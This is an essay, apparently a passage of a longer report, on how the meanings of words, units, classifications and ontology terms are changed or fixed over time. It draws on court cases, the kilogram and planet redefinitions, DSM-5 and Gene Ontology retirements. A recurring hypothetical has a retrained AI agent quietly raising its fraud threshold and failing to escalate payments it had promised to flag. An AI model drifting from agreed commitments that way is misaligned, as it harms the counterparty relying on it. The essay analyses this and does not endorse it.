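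The best argument for letting judges update the meaning of old words is that legislatures are slow. A small group can often block a repeal, so a fixed meaning may enforce a rule that no living majority would pass. This argument is stronger for constitutions. An amendment to the U.S. Constitution needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) notes. The states last ratified one in 1992. Supporters of living constitutionalism therefore want judges to develop general phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishments" case by case, much as they develop judge-made law. Critics reply that this moves the decision from voters to judges, whom voters can't easily remove.

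Canada has adopted a version of this approach. Under the British North America Act of 1867, the government could appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate. Five women from Alberta asked whether that included women. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada said no, because women could not hold public office in 1867 and the drafters would have named them if they had meant to change this. A year later the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, reversed the decision. Lord Sankey called the act "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits".

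The Persons Case is a less clear example of the living tree doctrine than its fame suggests. Lord Sankey also pointed out that the 1867 act elsewhere specified "male" subjects, which suggests that "persons" alone included both sexes from the start. A judge committed to the original meaning could have reached the same result on that ground. The doctrine mattered more in 2004, when the Supreme Court of Canada held that Parliament's power over "marriage", granted in the same act, allowed it to open marriage to same-sex couples, a use of the word that nobody in 1867 would have made.

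Legislatures can also intend a word's meaning to change. In a concurring opinion in Oliveira's case, reprinted by FindLaw, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that the 1925 meaning governed but added that Congress may write laws for changing circumstances. Her example was the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, in which Congress banned any "restraint of trade" and left courts to develop what the ban covers. This resembles the international rule for generic terms in permanent treaties, but that rule presumes the intention from the type of word, while Ginsburg looked for evidence about the particular statute.

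### Old meanings and new objects

Most defenders of original meaning accept that an old word can apply to new things. They keep the word's meaning fixed and let its application change, as Milanovic does with treaties.

In *Wisconsin Central*, the court had to decide whether a 1937 tax on railway workers' "money remuneration" applied to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a set price. Gorsuch defined "money" as it was understood in 1937, as a medium of exchange. That definition covers electronic transfers of wages, even if they were rare in 1937, because people now use them as a medium of exchange, but it excludes stock options because people don't buy everyday goods with stock. The court ruled five to four for the railways.

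Judge Richard Posner, who had heard the case in the lower court, agreed that the definition stays fixed but reached the opposite result. Courthouse News quotes his remark that sheep may once have been a form of money and "now stock is". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, found dictionaries from 1933 that also defined "money" as property that can be converted into money. About half of the employees in the case had the option's value paid straight into their bank accounts, like a wage. Fixing the meaning in the 1930s didn't settle the case, because the judges mainly disagreed about which of two 1930s senses Congress had used.

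The distinction between meaning and application is useful for A's promise. Suppose both parties read "high-risk" at signing as a 5% or greater chance of fraud, and a new payment app appears a year later. The promise covers payments through the app that reach 5%, although neither party had thought of them. If retraining moves A's threshold to 10%, A's meaning of "high-risk" has changed, and A can't describe its failure to escalate payments between 5% and 10% as a new application of the old rule. The distinction helps only if the parties can state the test, since several readings may fit the same record of flagged payments.

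### Five decisions about old words

| Decision | Disputed word | Text | Meaning adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) | "arms" | Second Amendment, 1791 | Weapons, including those not designed for military use | The city could not ban handguns in the home |
| *Wisconsin Central* (2018) | "money remuneration" | Railroad Retirement Tax Act, 1937 | Pay in a medium of exchange | The tax did not cover stock options |
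| *New Prime* (2019) | "contracts of employment" | Federal Arbitration Act, 1925 | Agreements to perform work | The exemption covered an independent contractor |
| *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) | "sex" | Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Biological distinction between male and female | Employers may not fire people for being gay or transgender |
| *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) | "jurisdiction" | Fourteenth Amendment, 1868 | Power to govern people within the territory | Children of temporary or unlawful residents are citizens at birth |

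In *Heller*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment extends to all weapons a person can carry, including kinds that did not exist at the founding, just as the protection of free speech extends to modern communications. But it also said that the protected weapons are those "in common use at the time", and it relied on present use to decide that handguns qualify. What Americans buy today therefore helps determine what a 1791 text protects. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that this is circular, because whether a weapon becomes common depends partly on whether legislatures have banned it.

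In *Bostock*, both sides accepted for the sake of argument that "sex" in 1964 referred to biological distinctions. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that if an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, the employee's sex is one reason for the firing. Few people in 1964 would have expected the Civil Rights Act to protect gay employees. Gorsuch, writing for the six-justice majority, replied that the limits of the drafters' imagination are no reason to ignore the words they enacted.

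The Cato Institute's *After Bostock, We're All Textualists Now* summarises the dissents. Justice Samuel Alito argued that an employer could refuse to hire any gay or transgender applicant without knowing the applicant's sex. Gorsuch answered that an employer who rejected everyone who ticked a box marked "black or Catholic" would be discriminating even without knowing which applied. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the majority had combined the literal meanings of separate words and missed the ordinary meaning of the phrase. *The Meaning of Sex* (Eskridge, Slocum and Gries, 2021) criticised all the opinions for accepting original meaning as the method without offering a coherent theory of how to apply an old statute over time.

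Their criticism is sound, because the distinction between meaning and application doesn't determine how abstract the fixed meaning should be. The result in *Bostock* follows if "discriminate because of sex" means treating someone worse for a reason that depends on their sex, but it is much harder to justify if the phrase means treating men or women worse as a group. Speakers in 1964 had no need to choose between these meanings, because they rarely discussed cases where the two led to different results.

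### Four readings of one phrase from 1868

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, people born in the United States are citizens if they are "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In January 2025 President Trump issued an order denying citizenship to children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or permanent resident. During argument the government's lawyer said the country now lives in a new world. Chief Justice John Roberts replied, "Well, it's a new world. It's the same Constitution," according to The Regulatory Review's *Contesting the Meaning of Citizenship* (2026).

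In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), Roberts's majority opinion relied on old sources to interpret "jurisdiction". An 1865 dictionary defined it as the power of governing or legislating, and an 1812 judgment described private foreign visitors as within it. Foreign ministers were exempt, and so were members of Indian tribes, whose governments the United States treated as partly sovereign. Other visitors had to obey American law, so their U.S.-born children were citizens. The vote on this constitutional question was five to four.

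Each of the four other justices also claimed to apply the 1868 text or its principles:

- Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, argued that people were subject to the jurisdiction of the country where they had their permanent home.
- Alito argued that the phrase covered only children who owed allegiance to no other country.
- Kavanaugh argued that the principles behind the amendment are fixed but that courts can recognise new exceptions that resemble the old ones. He thought illegal immigration on a large scale was a circumstance the drafters could not have fully anticipated. He still voted against the order because it conflicted with a statute from 1952.

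Kavanaugh took the distinction between meaning and application further than usual by applying an old exception, as well as an old rule, to new people. The only principle he could find behind the recognised exceptions was that the parents were citizens of other nations. Roberts objected that this principle would also have excluded Wong Kim Ark, the son of Chinese parents. The court recognised Wong as a citizen in 1898, and Kavanaugh accepted that result.

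Fixing the date meant that no justice could rely simply on what "jurisdiction" means to people now, or on what immigration policy ought to be. But nine justices with the same dictionaries, debates and precedents still produced four readings. An AI party's old reading could be easier to establish than the public meaning of an 1868 phrase, if someone kept a pinned version of the model.

### Licences that met a new medium

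Courts reading a private contract ask what the two parties agreed, since the public had no part in it. They often face this question when a copyright owner has licensed a work for one medium and a more profitable medium later appears.

In 1939 the composer Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney for $6,000. Disney could record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use in a motion picture, which became *Fantasia*. In 1991 Disney released the film on video and took in more than $360 million. The publisher Boosey & Hawkes, which by then held Stravinsky's rights, argued that the licence covered only showings in cinemas.

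A federal appeals court disagreed in 1998. It refused to adopt a rule favouring either composers or film companies and read the licence as it would any contract. The ordinary sense of the words favoured Disney because a film on video is still a motion picture, and whoever wants an exception to broad words has to bargain for it. The judges also noted evidence of a small market for watching films at home in 1939, so the new use was not wholly unforeseeable. They left for trial whether a separate clause about licensed theatres restricted the grant.

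Random House lost a similar dispute. Its contracts with William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker, signed between the 1960s and the 1980s, gave it the right to publish their works "in book form". In 2001 a start-up called Rosetta Books began selling the same novels as e-books under new agreements with the writers. A federal judge refused to stop the sales, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2002. The judge noted that Random House's own dictionary described a book as usually consisting of sheets of paper bound together. The contracts also listed book-club and reprint editions separately, which would have been unnecessary if "in book form" covered every version of the text.

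| Year of licence | Words | New medium | Who got the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Right to make and exhibit motion pictures | Television | The film company (*Bartsch v. MGM*, 1968) |
| 1939 | "In any manner, medium or form", for a motion picture | Home video | The film company, subject to the theatre clause (*Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney*, 1998) |
| 1969 | Exhibition "by means of television" | Videocassettes | The copyright owner (*Cohen v. Paramount*, 1988) |
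| 1960s to 1980s | "In book form" | E-books | The authors (*Random House v. Rosetta Books*, 2001) |
| 1971 | Electronic means "now known or hereafter invented" | E-books | The publisher (*HarperCollins v. Open Road*, 2014) |

In these cases, licensees tended to win when the licence described a kind of work, such as a motion picture, and to lose when it described a physical form or a way of delivering the work. As in *Bostock*, the outcome depends on how general the description is, but the parties to a contract can choose how general to make it and pay accordingly.

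When a new use brings an unforeseen gain, courts decide who owns that use, and the owner keeps all the proceeds unless the contract provides otherwise. Stravinsky had accepted a flat fee, so if Disney's licence covered video, his successors got nothing from it. The publisher won under the 1971 contract for the children's novel *Julie of the Wolves*, but the clause also required the author's consent to electronic uses and gave her half of the proceeds. That was fairer than giving everything to one side, and it was possible because the drafters had admitted that they didn't know what new uses would emerge.

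These cases are a limited guide to agreements with AI agents, because the developer of A decides when to retrain it, while neither Stravinsky nor Disney decided when home video would arrive.

### How judges look for an old meaning

Judges usually start with dictionaries from the period. In Oliveira's case, none of the dictionaries the parties cited defined "contract of employment", which suggested that it wasn't a technical term, but they treated "employment" as roughly a synonym for "work". The court then found that judgments and statutes of the time applied the phrase to independent contractors, and noted that the 1925 act referred to "workers", not "employees". The decision was unanimous, partly because these kinds of evidence agreed.

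Dictionaries list the senses a word can have but rarely show which one a reader would assume in a given sentence. Corpus linguists try to find out by searching large collections of text and counting how people used the word. Judges who use this method can still disagree. In *People v. Harris* (2016), the Michigan Supreme Court had to decide whether "information" in a statute included false statements. The majority and the dissent searched the same collection of American English and reached opposite conclusions.

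Counts of word use have also cast doubt on part of *Heller*, where the court read "bear arms" as carrying weapons for use in a confrontation. The linguist Dennis Baron found about 1,500 uses of the phrase in texts from the 17th and 18th centuries, and only a handful did not concern war, soldiering or other organised armed action. His count is good evidence of the usual sense, but people may have written about armies far more often than about someone carrying a pistol for protection, so a use that was rare in print may still have been normal.

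In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia compared these methods with the judgements of ordinary people. Participants decided whether terms such as "vehicle" covered various objects, some using a dictionary definition and others using examples from a corpus. Those using the dictionary tended to apply the terms more broadly, while those using the corpus tended to apply them more narrowly, centring on typical examples such as cars. A judge's choice of tool can therefore decide a borderline case.

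### Asking a language model

In May 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court suggested that judges might ask language models too. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* raised the question of whether installing a trampoline level with the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which both said that the work could count. The court decided the case on another ground, so the answers did not affect the result. Newsom argued that the models learn from a huge amount of everyday text, cost little to use, and can take account of context that a dictionary entry lacks.

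That September, Newsom returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" the cashier. He asked three models about the phrase, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in length and wording but shared a common core, and he compared the variation to the way people describe the same idea differently. The comparison overstates the similarity, because repeating a question measures the randomness of a model's answers, and thirty answers from three models are not the views of thirty speakers.

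Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that language models could help courts estimate what contract terms mean and how ambiguous they are, much more cheaply than experts or long hearings could. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who favour corpus linguistics, object that a model gives an answer without showing the examples of usage behind it, so nobody can check how it was reached.

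Tests published in 2025 found that language models' answers about legal meaning were unstable. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found that models' judgements depended heavily on the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of turning its output into an answer. *Not Ready for the Bench*, by Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, found that changing only the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers correlated weakly to moderately with those of human participants, and the strength of the correlation varied a great deal between models and question formats. Newer models may be steadier, but a judge who asks one question in one form can't tell whether the answer would change if the question were reworded. Each side in a lawsuit could also look for the wording that favours it.

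Old texts are a further difficulty because a model's training text is mostly recent. If asked what "employment" means, a model is likely to give the modern sense that the court rejected in Oliveira's case. If the prompt mentions 1925, the model can discuss the word's history, but it then draws on later writing about the period as well as texts from the time. A model trained only on text from before the statute would provide better evidence of what the word meant then, if enough such text survives.

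Providers also withdraw models, as Facchini's repeated audit showed, so if a court relies on a rented model, nobody may be able to rerun the court's query later.

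## How do scientific and medical bodies redefine a term that others rely on?

Scientific and medical bodies sometimes change a definition on purpose, on a date they announce, knowing that laws, contracts and medical records depend on it, whereas judges usually encounter a word after its meaning has changed. A developer that retrains A is in a similar position to these bodies, though it may not think of the update as a redefinition. Since 2006 such bodies have redefined the kilogram, the American foot, "planet" and autism, and they differed widely in how they treated people who relied on the old definitions.

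### A kilogram that matches the old one

From 1889 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. The cylinder weighed exactly 1 kg by definition, just as A's old version is right by definition about how it read the terms at signing. Over the next century the cylinder's official copies drifted from it by about 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost some.

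The General Conference on Weights and Measures, where member states vote on units, replaced the cylinder with a number. The CGPM (2018), to use its French initials, fixed the Planck constant h at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds from 20 May 2019. This constant links the energy of light to its frequency (E = hν). Its unit, the joule second, is a kilogram times a square metre per second, so anyone who has the metre, the second and a fixed h also has the kilogram. Combining E = hν with E = mc², slides from the BIPM (2018), the conference's permanent bureau, give

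1 kg = 1.475… × 10⁴⁰ · h · Δν / c²

where Δν is the caesium frequency that defines the second and c is the speed of light.

Before fixing the value of the Planck constant, h, physicists had to measure it using the old definition of the kilogram, which they could do in two ways. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, which quantum electrical standards relate to h. The other method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. In 2013, an expert committee on mass required consistent values of h from at least three independent experiments, including both methods. Each value could have an uncertainty of at most 5 parts in 100 million, and at least one had to reach 2 parts in 100 million. The results available in 2017 agreed slightly less well than their stated uncertainties implied, so the group that combined them multiplied those uncertainties by 1.7.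 The final value still had an uncertainty of only 1 part in 100 million.

The conference then fixed the value of h, which had been uncertain, and stopped defining the cylinder's mass as exactly 1 kg. Since the change took effect in May 2019, the cylinder's mass has been known to be 1 kg only to within about 10 micrograms. Detecting a difference that small is like weighing a 100-tonne load to the nearest gram.

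This continuity condition requires the new definition to give the same results as the old one, except for differences too small to detect under the old one. The condition held for mass but not quite for electricity. On the same day, the conference abolished the agreed values that laboratories had used since 1990 to calibrate voltage and resistance. The volt shifted by about 1 part in 10 million, which moved a laboratory's 10-volt reference by about a microvolt.

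A's developer could apply the same condition by measuring how often the old version's answers differ when it is asked the same question twice. Suppose the old A is asked twice about the same 1,000 transactions and gives different answers on 4 of them. A successor that differs from the old A on about 4 would be continuous in the kilogram's sense, but one that differs on 30 would not.

### The planned new second

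Since 1967 the second has been defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a particular radiation from caesium atoms. Clocks that use visible light are now far more accurate. AIST's *1秒が変わる？* (2026), an article from the institute that keeps Japan's measurement standards, puts the error of a caesium clock at about one second in 100 million years and that of the best optical clocks at one in tens of billions of years. To keep the length of the second the same when they redefine it, physicists will measure the frequency of an optical clock in caesium seconds and then fix that number, as they did with the Planck constant, h. *Finnish optical clock sets new accuracy record*, from the Finnish research centre VTT, reports a ten-month measurement of this kind. Its uncertainty was 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one second in about 320 million years, and was limited by the caesium clocks.

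The schedule for redefining the second has slipped. CGPM's *Resolution 5* (2022) called for a proposal by 2026 on which kind of atom to use. The conference's advisers on timekeeping, the CCTF (2025), reported no consensus on the atom, or even on whether to use one kind or an average over several. Some comparisons between optical clocks also gave inconsistent results, and no two laboratories had compared clocks of the same type to within 5 parts in 10¹⁸. *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL* (Senaviratne, 2026) still listed agreement at that level as a requirement in September 2026.

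Noël Dimarcq, who chairs the timekeeping advisers, told the CIPM, the committee that prepares the conference's decisions, that the October 2026 meeting could not choose a new definition of the second and that users had no urgent need for one. In *Special Session* (2026), Dimarcq kept 2030 as the target. Caesium clocks will keep running during a transition period after the change. Requiring agreement first slows the change, but the delay does little harm because a working definition is already in place.

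### Two feet for sixty-three years

In 1959 the US government set the yard at 0.9144 metres, which makes a foot exactly 0.3048 metres. According to The American Surveyor's *U.S. survey foot = 12/39.37 meter* (2023), it let the national mapping agency keep the older foot of 1200/3937 metres until the agency readjusted its survey network. The readjustment came in 1986, and 40 jurisdictions kept the old foot anyway. The ratio between the two is

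1200 / (3937 × 0.3048) = 1200 / 1199.9976 ≈ 1.000002

so the survey foot is longer by two parts per million. On a lot 100 feet wide the difference is 0.06 millimetres, which nobody would notice. But state coordinate systems measure from an origin that can be millions of feet away. If a deed puts the corner of a lot 5,000,000 survey feet east and 3,000,000 north of the origin, a builder who takes these for international feet will place the corner 10 feet too far west and 6 feet too far south, an error of nearly 12 feet. A tiny relative change was harmless for one use of the word and serious for another, and only people who knew how others used it could have told which.

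Two federal agencies jointly ended the arrangement with a Federal Register notice, *Deprecation of the United States (U.S.) Survey Foot* (2020). Under the National Geodetic Survey's *Final Determination on Retiring the U.S. Survey Foot*, the international foot replaced the survey foot in all applications after 31 December 2022. But the agencies could not change state law. According to a federal mapping committee, the FGDC (2023), 28 of 56 jurisdictions had written the survey foot into legislation, 12 more had adopted it by notice, and six had legislated for the international foot. The agencies can still put pressure on states to switch because the next national coordinate system will support only the international foot. Anyone who uses old coordinates still has to know that they are in survey feet.

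Ending the exemption forced surveyors and states to change software and statutes, but leaving it in place for so long had also harmed people who confused the two definitions of the foot. The 1959 exemption was meant to last until a particular event instead of a fixed date, and most states ignored the event when it came.

### Eight planets by show of hands

The kilogram's redefinition aimed to change no measurement. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) changed which things a word covers, and did so deliberately. Astronomers had found a body about the size of Pluto beyond Neptune, so they had to admit more planets or drop one. On 24 August 2006, at a meeting in Prague, the IAU (2006) decided that a planet in the solar system is a body that

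- orbits the sun;
- has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape;
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto failed the last test and became a "dwarf planet". The resolution also lists the eight planets by name, so it settles every known case even if someone disputes how clear a neighbourhood must be.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) passed its definition of a planet by a large majority, but nobody counted the votes. The count usually quoted, 237 to 157 with 17 abstentions, comes from a separate resolution on Pluto's status. Those 411 voters were fewer than one in six of the astronomers who had attended the meeting. Eight days before the vote, an IAU committee had proposed a definition that would have given the solar system twelve planets, according to The Space Review's *Inside the planet definition process*.

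The AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), a society of planetary scientists, told teachers that October that many astronomers were content with the IAU's definition of a planet, but others had objected at once to how the IAU drafted the resolutions and ran the vote. About 300 scientists signed a petition that year refusing to use the definition. Some objections concern the definition itself, which covers only bodies that orbit the sun and so leaves out the thousands of planets around other stars. Philip Metzger and colleagues argued in 2022 that planetary scientists classify bodies by their geology and should count large round moons as planets too.

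Critics also point out that no planet has a perfectly clear orbit. Jupiter and Earth, for example, both share theirs with asteroids. The criterion still separates planets from dwarf planets by a wide margin, at least in our solar system. Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that Mars, the planet with the smallest margin, has about 5,100 times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Ceres, the dwarf planet that comes closest, has about a third. In Norton's terms the space is sparse, so a loose criterion does no harm because no object is near the boundary.

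The IAU made no provision for anyone who had relied on the old list, whether or not the word still referred to the same things. *Pluto Demoted* reports that the astronomer Mike Brown, whose team had found the new body, said he had "no longer discovered a planet" but accepted the loss as good science. If a donor had paid a museum in 2005 for a model of every planet, to be delivered in 2007, the resolution would not have settled whether the museum should build Pluto. The IAU adopted the definition only for its own usage, and in 2007 New Mexico's House of Representatives declared Pluto a planet whenever it passes through the state's skies.

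### Keeping an old diagnosis

A change in a medical definition can cause people to lose treatment. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the manual that American clinicians and insurers use to classify mental disorders. Its fourth edition, DSM-IV, had separate diagnoses for autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and a residual category called PDD-NOS. In May 2013 the fifth edition, DSM-5, merged them into autism spectrum disorder. A diagnosis now requires both persistent difficulties with social communication and restricted, repetitive behaviour.

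Some people with the residual diagnosis showed little repetitive behaviour. The Transmitter's *Despite fears, DSM-5 is a step forward* describes the worry that clinicians would move them to a new category, social communication disorder, which might bring fewer services. Spectrum, an autism news site, reported the researcher Helen Tager-Flusberg's view that there was little evidence the new category was reliable or valid.

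Estimates of how many people would lose their diagnosis vary by study. McPartland, Reichow and Volkmar (2012) applied the draft criteria to the records of 657 people from the DSM-IV trials and found that only 61% qualified. Only 25% of those with Asperger's disorder did. Clinicians had made those records in the 1990s with the old criteria in mind, so they may have left out signs that count only under the new ones, such as unusual reactions to sounds or textures. Huerta and colleagues (2012), working mainly from parents' reports on 4,453 children, found that 91% still qualified. Maenner and colleagues (2014) used files from a federal monitoring programme and found that 5,339 (81%) of the 6,577 children who counted as autistic under DSM-IV met the new criteria, while 304 other children met only the new ones.

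Like A's update, the change that Maenner and colleagues studied removed some cases (1,238) and added others (304). All three studies, though, applied criteria to existing files. A clinician can ask the person about anything the file omits, so the true loss was probably nearer the lower estimates.

When the American Psychiatric Association replaced three diagnoses with autism spectrum disorder in DSM-5, it made provision for people who already had one of them. *DSM-5 and autism*, from Autism Speaks, quotes the manual's note that anyone with a "well-established" diagnosis under one of the three old names should now receive the new one. Lawyers call this grandfathering. It let the association change the criteria without asking existing patients to qualify again, although people attached to the name Asperger's lost it as an official term.

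Under this kind of protection, a child whose clinician diagnosed PDD-NOS in 2012 keeps a diagnosis that a child with identical difficulties, first assessed in 2014, may not get. It also complicates comparisons over time, because for years afterwards "autism spectrum disorder" has covered both people who meet the new criteria and people who met the old ones.

### Which tools need an authority

| Term | Does the new definition give the same results? | Start | Provision for those who relied on the old one | Who follows it |
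|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilogram | Yes, to about 10 micrograms | 20 May 2019 | None needed in trade | Member states and their laboratories |
| Survey foot | To two parts per million, too coarse for coordinates | After 31 December 2022 | Old records stay in old feet | Federal agencies, and states as they choose |
| Planet | No, by design | Day of the vote | None | The IAU, and others as they choose |
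| Autism | For most people, estimates vary | May 2013 | Existing diagnoses carry over | Clinicians and insurers that use the manual |

Even a long-established authority depends on its users. The conference on weights and measures also governs UTC, the time scale behind civil clocks, which now gains a leap second whenever the earth's rotation falls too far behind. 罗 (2026) reported in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* that the conference had decided to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027 and let UTC drift from the earth's rotation by up to an hour instead of 0.9 seconds. When the CIPM discussed the plan in 2025, Dimarcq warned that industry might bypass UTC if the change came too late.

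A and B have no such body above them, and a start date works only if both switch together. A can announce that its new reading of "high-risk" applies from 1 March, but unless B accepts this, two readings will be in use, as two definitions of the foot were after 1959. Neither party can rule on disputed cases either, because the other has no reason to accept its list in the way most astronomers accepted the IAU's list of eight planets.

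The parties can use a continuity condition without a central authority if they have a record of the old reading and an agreed tolerance. B can check the condition without trusting A if B holds the anchor cases. The tolerance has to suit the use, since two parts per million was close enough for land lots but too loose for coordinates. The parties also lack independent laboratories like those that checked the kilogram, so if A's developer runs the only comparison, B has to trust the developer's result.

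Grandfathering also works between two parties, but it protects less than it did for patients. A could promise to keep escalating payments from every account its old version had flagged, even if the new version would not flag them. That would protect those accounts' existing status, but most of what B bargained for concerns payments from accounts the old version never judged, and the parties would still need a pinned model for those.

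## How do databases and formal ontologies change terms without breaking their users?

A clinician who finds "Asperger's disorder" in an old file can work out what it meant, but a program usually can't, because it only matches identifiers and applies the rules attached to them. People who maintain vocabularies for software have therefore developed ways to record what happened to each term.

A formal ontology is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a field. Each kind is represented by a term with an identifier, a label, a definition and logical links to other terms. If a biology ontology states that every kinase is an enzyme, a search for enzymes also finds proteins tagged only as kinases. If an editor removes that link, the search no longer finds those proteins, even though the data hasn't changed.

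### Old data, new version

Klein and Fensel's *Ontology versioning on the Semantic Web* (2001) sorts changes to an ontology into four types, according to whether the new version can interpret data tagged with the old one and whether the old version can interpret data tagged with the new one.

| Type of change | New version reads old data | Old version reads new data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compatible | Yes | Yes | Rewording a description |
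| Backward compatible | Yes | No | Adding a separate term |
| Upward compatible | No | Yes | Removing a separate term |
| Incompatible | No | No | Moving a term in the hierarchy |

A's update is incompatible because the new version rejects 20 of the old flags and the old version would reject 10 of the new ones. The table describes the worst case, in which the data use every term. A data source that uses only unchanged terms still works after an incompatible revision.

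Klein and Fensel's main example is Dutch higher education. The first version of their ontology defines a university as an institute that provides academic education. A later version adds a separate term for professional institutes, a backward-compatible change. In 2000 the government allowed both types to call themselves universities, so a third version defines a university as providing either kind of education. A web page tagged "university" under the first version is still about a university under the third, but a program can no longer conclude that the institute is academic. A program still using the first version would wrongly classify a professional institute tagged "university" as academic.

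How much a program can recover after an ontology changes depends on what the editors kept. If they replace the ontology silently, the program may draw wrong conclusions. If they announce the change but remove the old version, it can't determine which terms have kept their meaning. If they keep both versions, it can compare definitions, and an explicit link shows that the new "university" covers both old terms. Businesses that rent a model often can't make this comparison, because the provider announces a replacement and then withdraws the old model.

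Klein and Fensel also proposed a numbering scheme in which an incompatible change raises the major version number and a backward-compatible one raises the minor number. Each dataset cites the lowest version that contains every term it uses. If version 1.1 adds a term D and version 1.2 adds E, a dataset that uses D but not E cites 1.1 and can be read with any later 1.x version. A program can check compatibility by comparing version numbers, but a person still has to decide which changes affect meaning. The Dublin Core group, which maintains terms for describing documents, once issued new identifiers when it had only made its definitions more precise. Libraries then had to handle several identifiers for equivalent concepts, until the group settled on one identifier for all versions.

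### How a term retires

The main language for formal ontologies is OWL, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium. An OWL ontology can have a permanent identifier and a separate one for each version. Ontobee's *Gene Ontology* page, for example, lists a version address containing the release date 2025-07-22. Maintainers can also add notes that identify a prior version, state whether the new version is compatible with it, and mark terms as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using them. Programs that draw logical conclusions from an ontology ignore these notes, so a developer has to write software that checks them.

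If an ontology puts its version number in the prefix of every term's identifier, authors have to remember which version introduced each term. In a 2002 message to the group designing OWL, Heflin gave the example of an ontology that gains one term a day for ten days, leaving authors with 11 versions to keep track of. The large biomedical ontologies instead keep one identifier per term across releases. This works only if an identifier's meaning never changes.

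OBO Foundry's *Principle* on stable meanings, a rule shared by many of these projects, requires editors to create a new term if a new definition would substantially change what the old one refers to. If the old term is no longer useful, they retire it as follows:

1. Mark it as deprecated and add "obsolete" to its label.
2. Remove its logical links to other terms, and replace or remove it wherever other terms use it.
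3. Keep the identifier and, preferably, the definition.
4. Record an exact substitute under "replaced by", or possible substitutes under "consider".

Software can follow a "replaced by" link automatically, whereas a "consider" link needs a person's judgement, as obophenotype's *Keep terms up-to-date* explains.

The OBO Foundry also gives an example of a change that needs no new term. A phosphoprotein is a protein with at least one phosphorylated residue. If a study found 2,000 more of them, the term would have more known members but the same meaning. By the same rule, "high-risk" would need a new term if A's threshold moved, but not if A only found more payments that met the existing threshold.

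The Gene Ontology (GO), a vocabulary for what genes do, retired "ribosomal chaperone activity", GO:0000005. The term meant helping to assemble ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, without being part of the finished ribosome. According to OAK's *Looking up obsoleted entities*, the editors retired it because it described a class of gene products and a biological process, when it was supposed to describe a molecular function. Its record gives three candidates:

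| Identifier | Term | What it would assert about a protein |
|---|---|---|
| GO:0042254 | Ribosome biogenesis | It takes part in making ribosomes |
| GO:0044183 | Protein folding chaperone | It binds a protein or complex to help with folding |
| GO:0051082 | Unfolded protein binding | It binds unfolded proteins |

Suppose a database tagged a protein with GO:0000005 because ribosomes failed to assemble without it. That evidence supports "ribosome biogenesis" but has no bearing on folding, so a curator should replace the tag with "ribosome biogenesis". A program that matched the old name, "ribosomal chaperone activity", could choose *unfolded protein binding* instead, because the zebrafish database ZFIN lists the old name as a synonym for that term. The program would then assert, without evidence, that the protein binds unfolded proteins.

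SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for electronic health records, keeps similar records. Its maintainers make a concept inactive instead of deleting it, and record the reason and a historical link. A duplicate gets a "same as" link to the surviving concept, an outdated concept may get a "replaced by" link, and an ambiguous one gets "possibly equivalent to" links to concepts for its possible meanings. A patient's file can keep the code that the doctor entered, and a search for the current concept can follow the links back to find that code.

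### How much changes between releases

The Gene Ontology (GO) had 38,560 terms in March 2026 and 38,263 in June, according to its *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) and *Important* (2026). That is a net loss of 297, or 0.8%. Turnover may be much larger, because retiring 500 terms and adding 203 would give the same net loss. The project publishes a file of changes with each release, and users need that file more than the total.

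Past rates of change are also a weak guide to how much the next release will change. *Structural Changes in Gene Ontology Reveal Modular and Complex Representations* (2025) examined 15 years of releases and found occasional large reorganisations as well as small additions. In 2019 the editors removed broad "part" terms from the branch on cell components and split it into separate areas for anatomical structures and protein complexes.

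Counting retired terms misses those that kept their identifier while their use changed. In 2011 Shenghui Wang, Stefan Schlobach and Michel Klein proposed comparing a concept's label, definition and members separately between versions. A common measure for definitions and members is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

J(M₁, M₂) = |M₁ ∩ M₂| / |M₁ ∪ M₂|

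The table applies it to the Dutch example, supposing there were 14 academic and 36 professional institutes and all of them took the name "university".

| Compared | "University" | "High-risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Same word | Same word |
| Definition | 1 of 3 distinct statements shared: 0.33 | A has no written definition |
| Members | 14 of 50: 0.28 | 30 of 60: 0.50 |

A check on labels alone would find no change in either case. Comparing members or definitions can suggest a change of meaning where there is none, since newly discovered phosphoproteins would lower the member score and rewording a definition can lower the definition score. For A, only the members are available. A retrained model doesn't come with a list of the concepts that training has split, merged or dropped.

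### Tariff promises in customs codes

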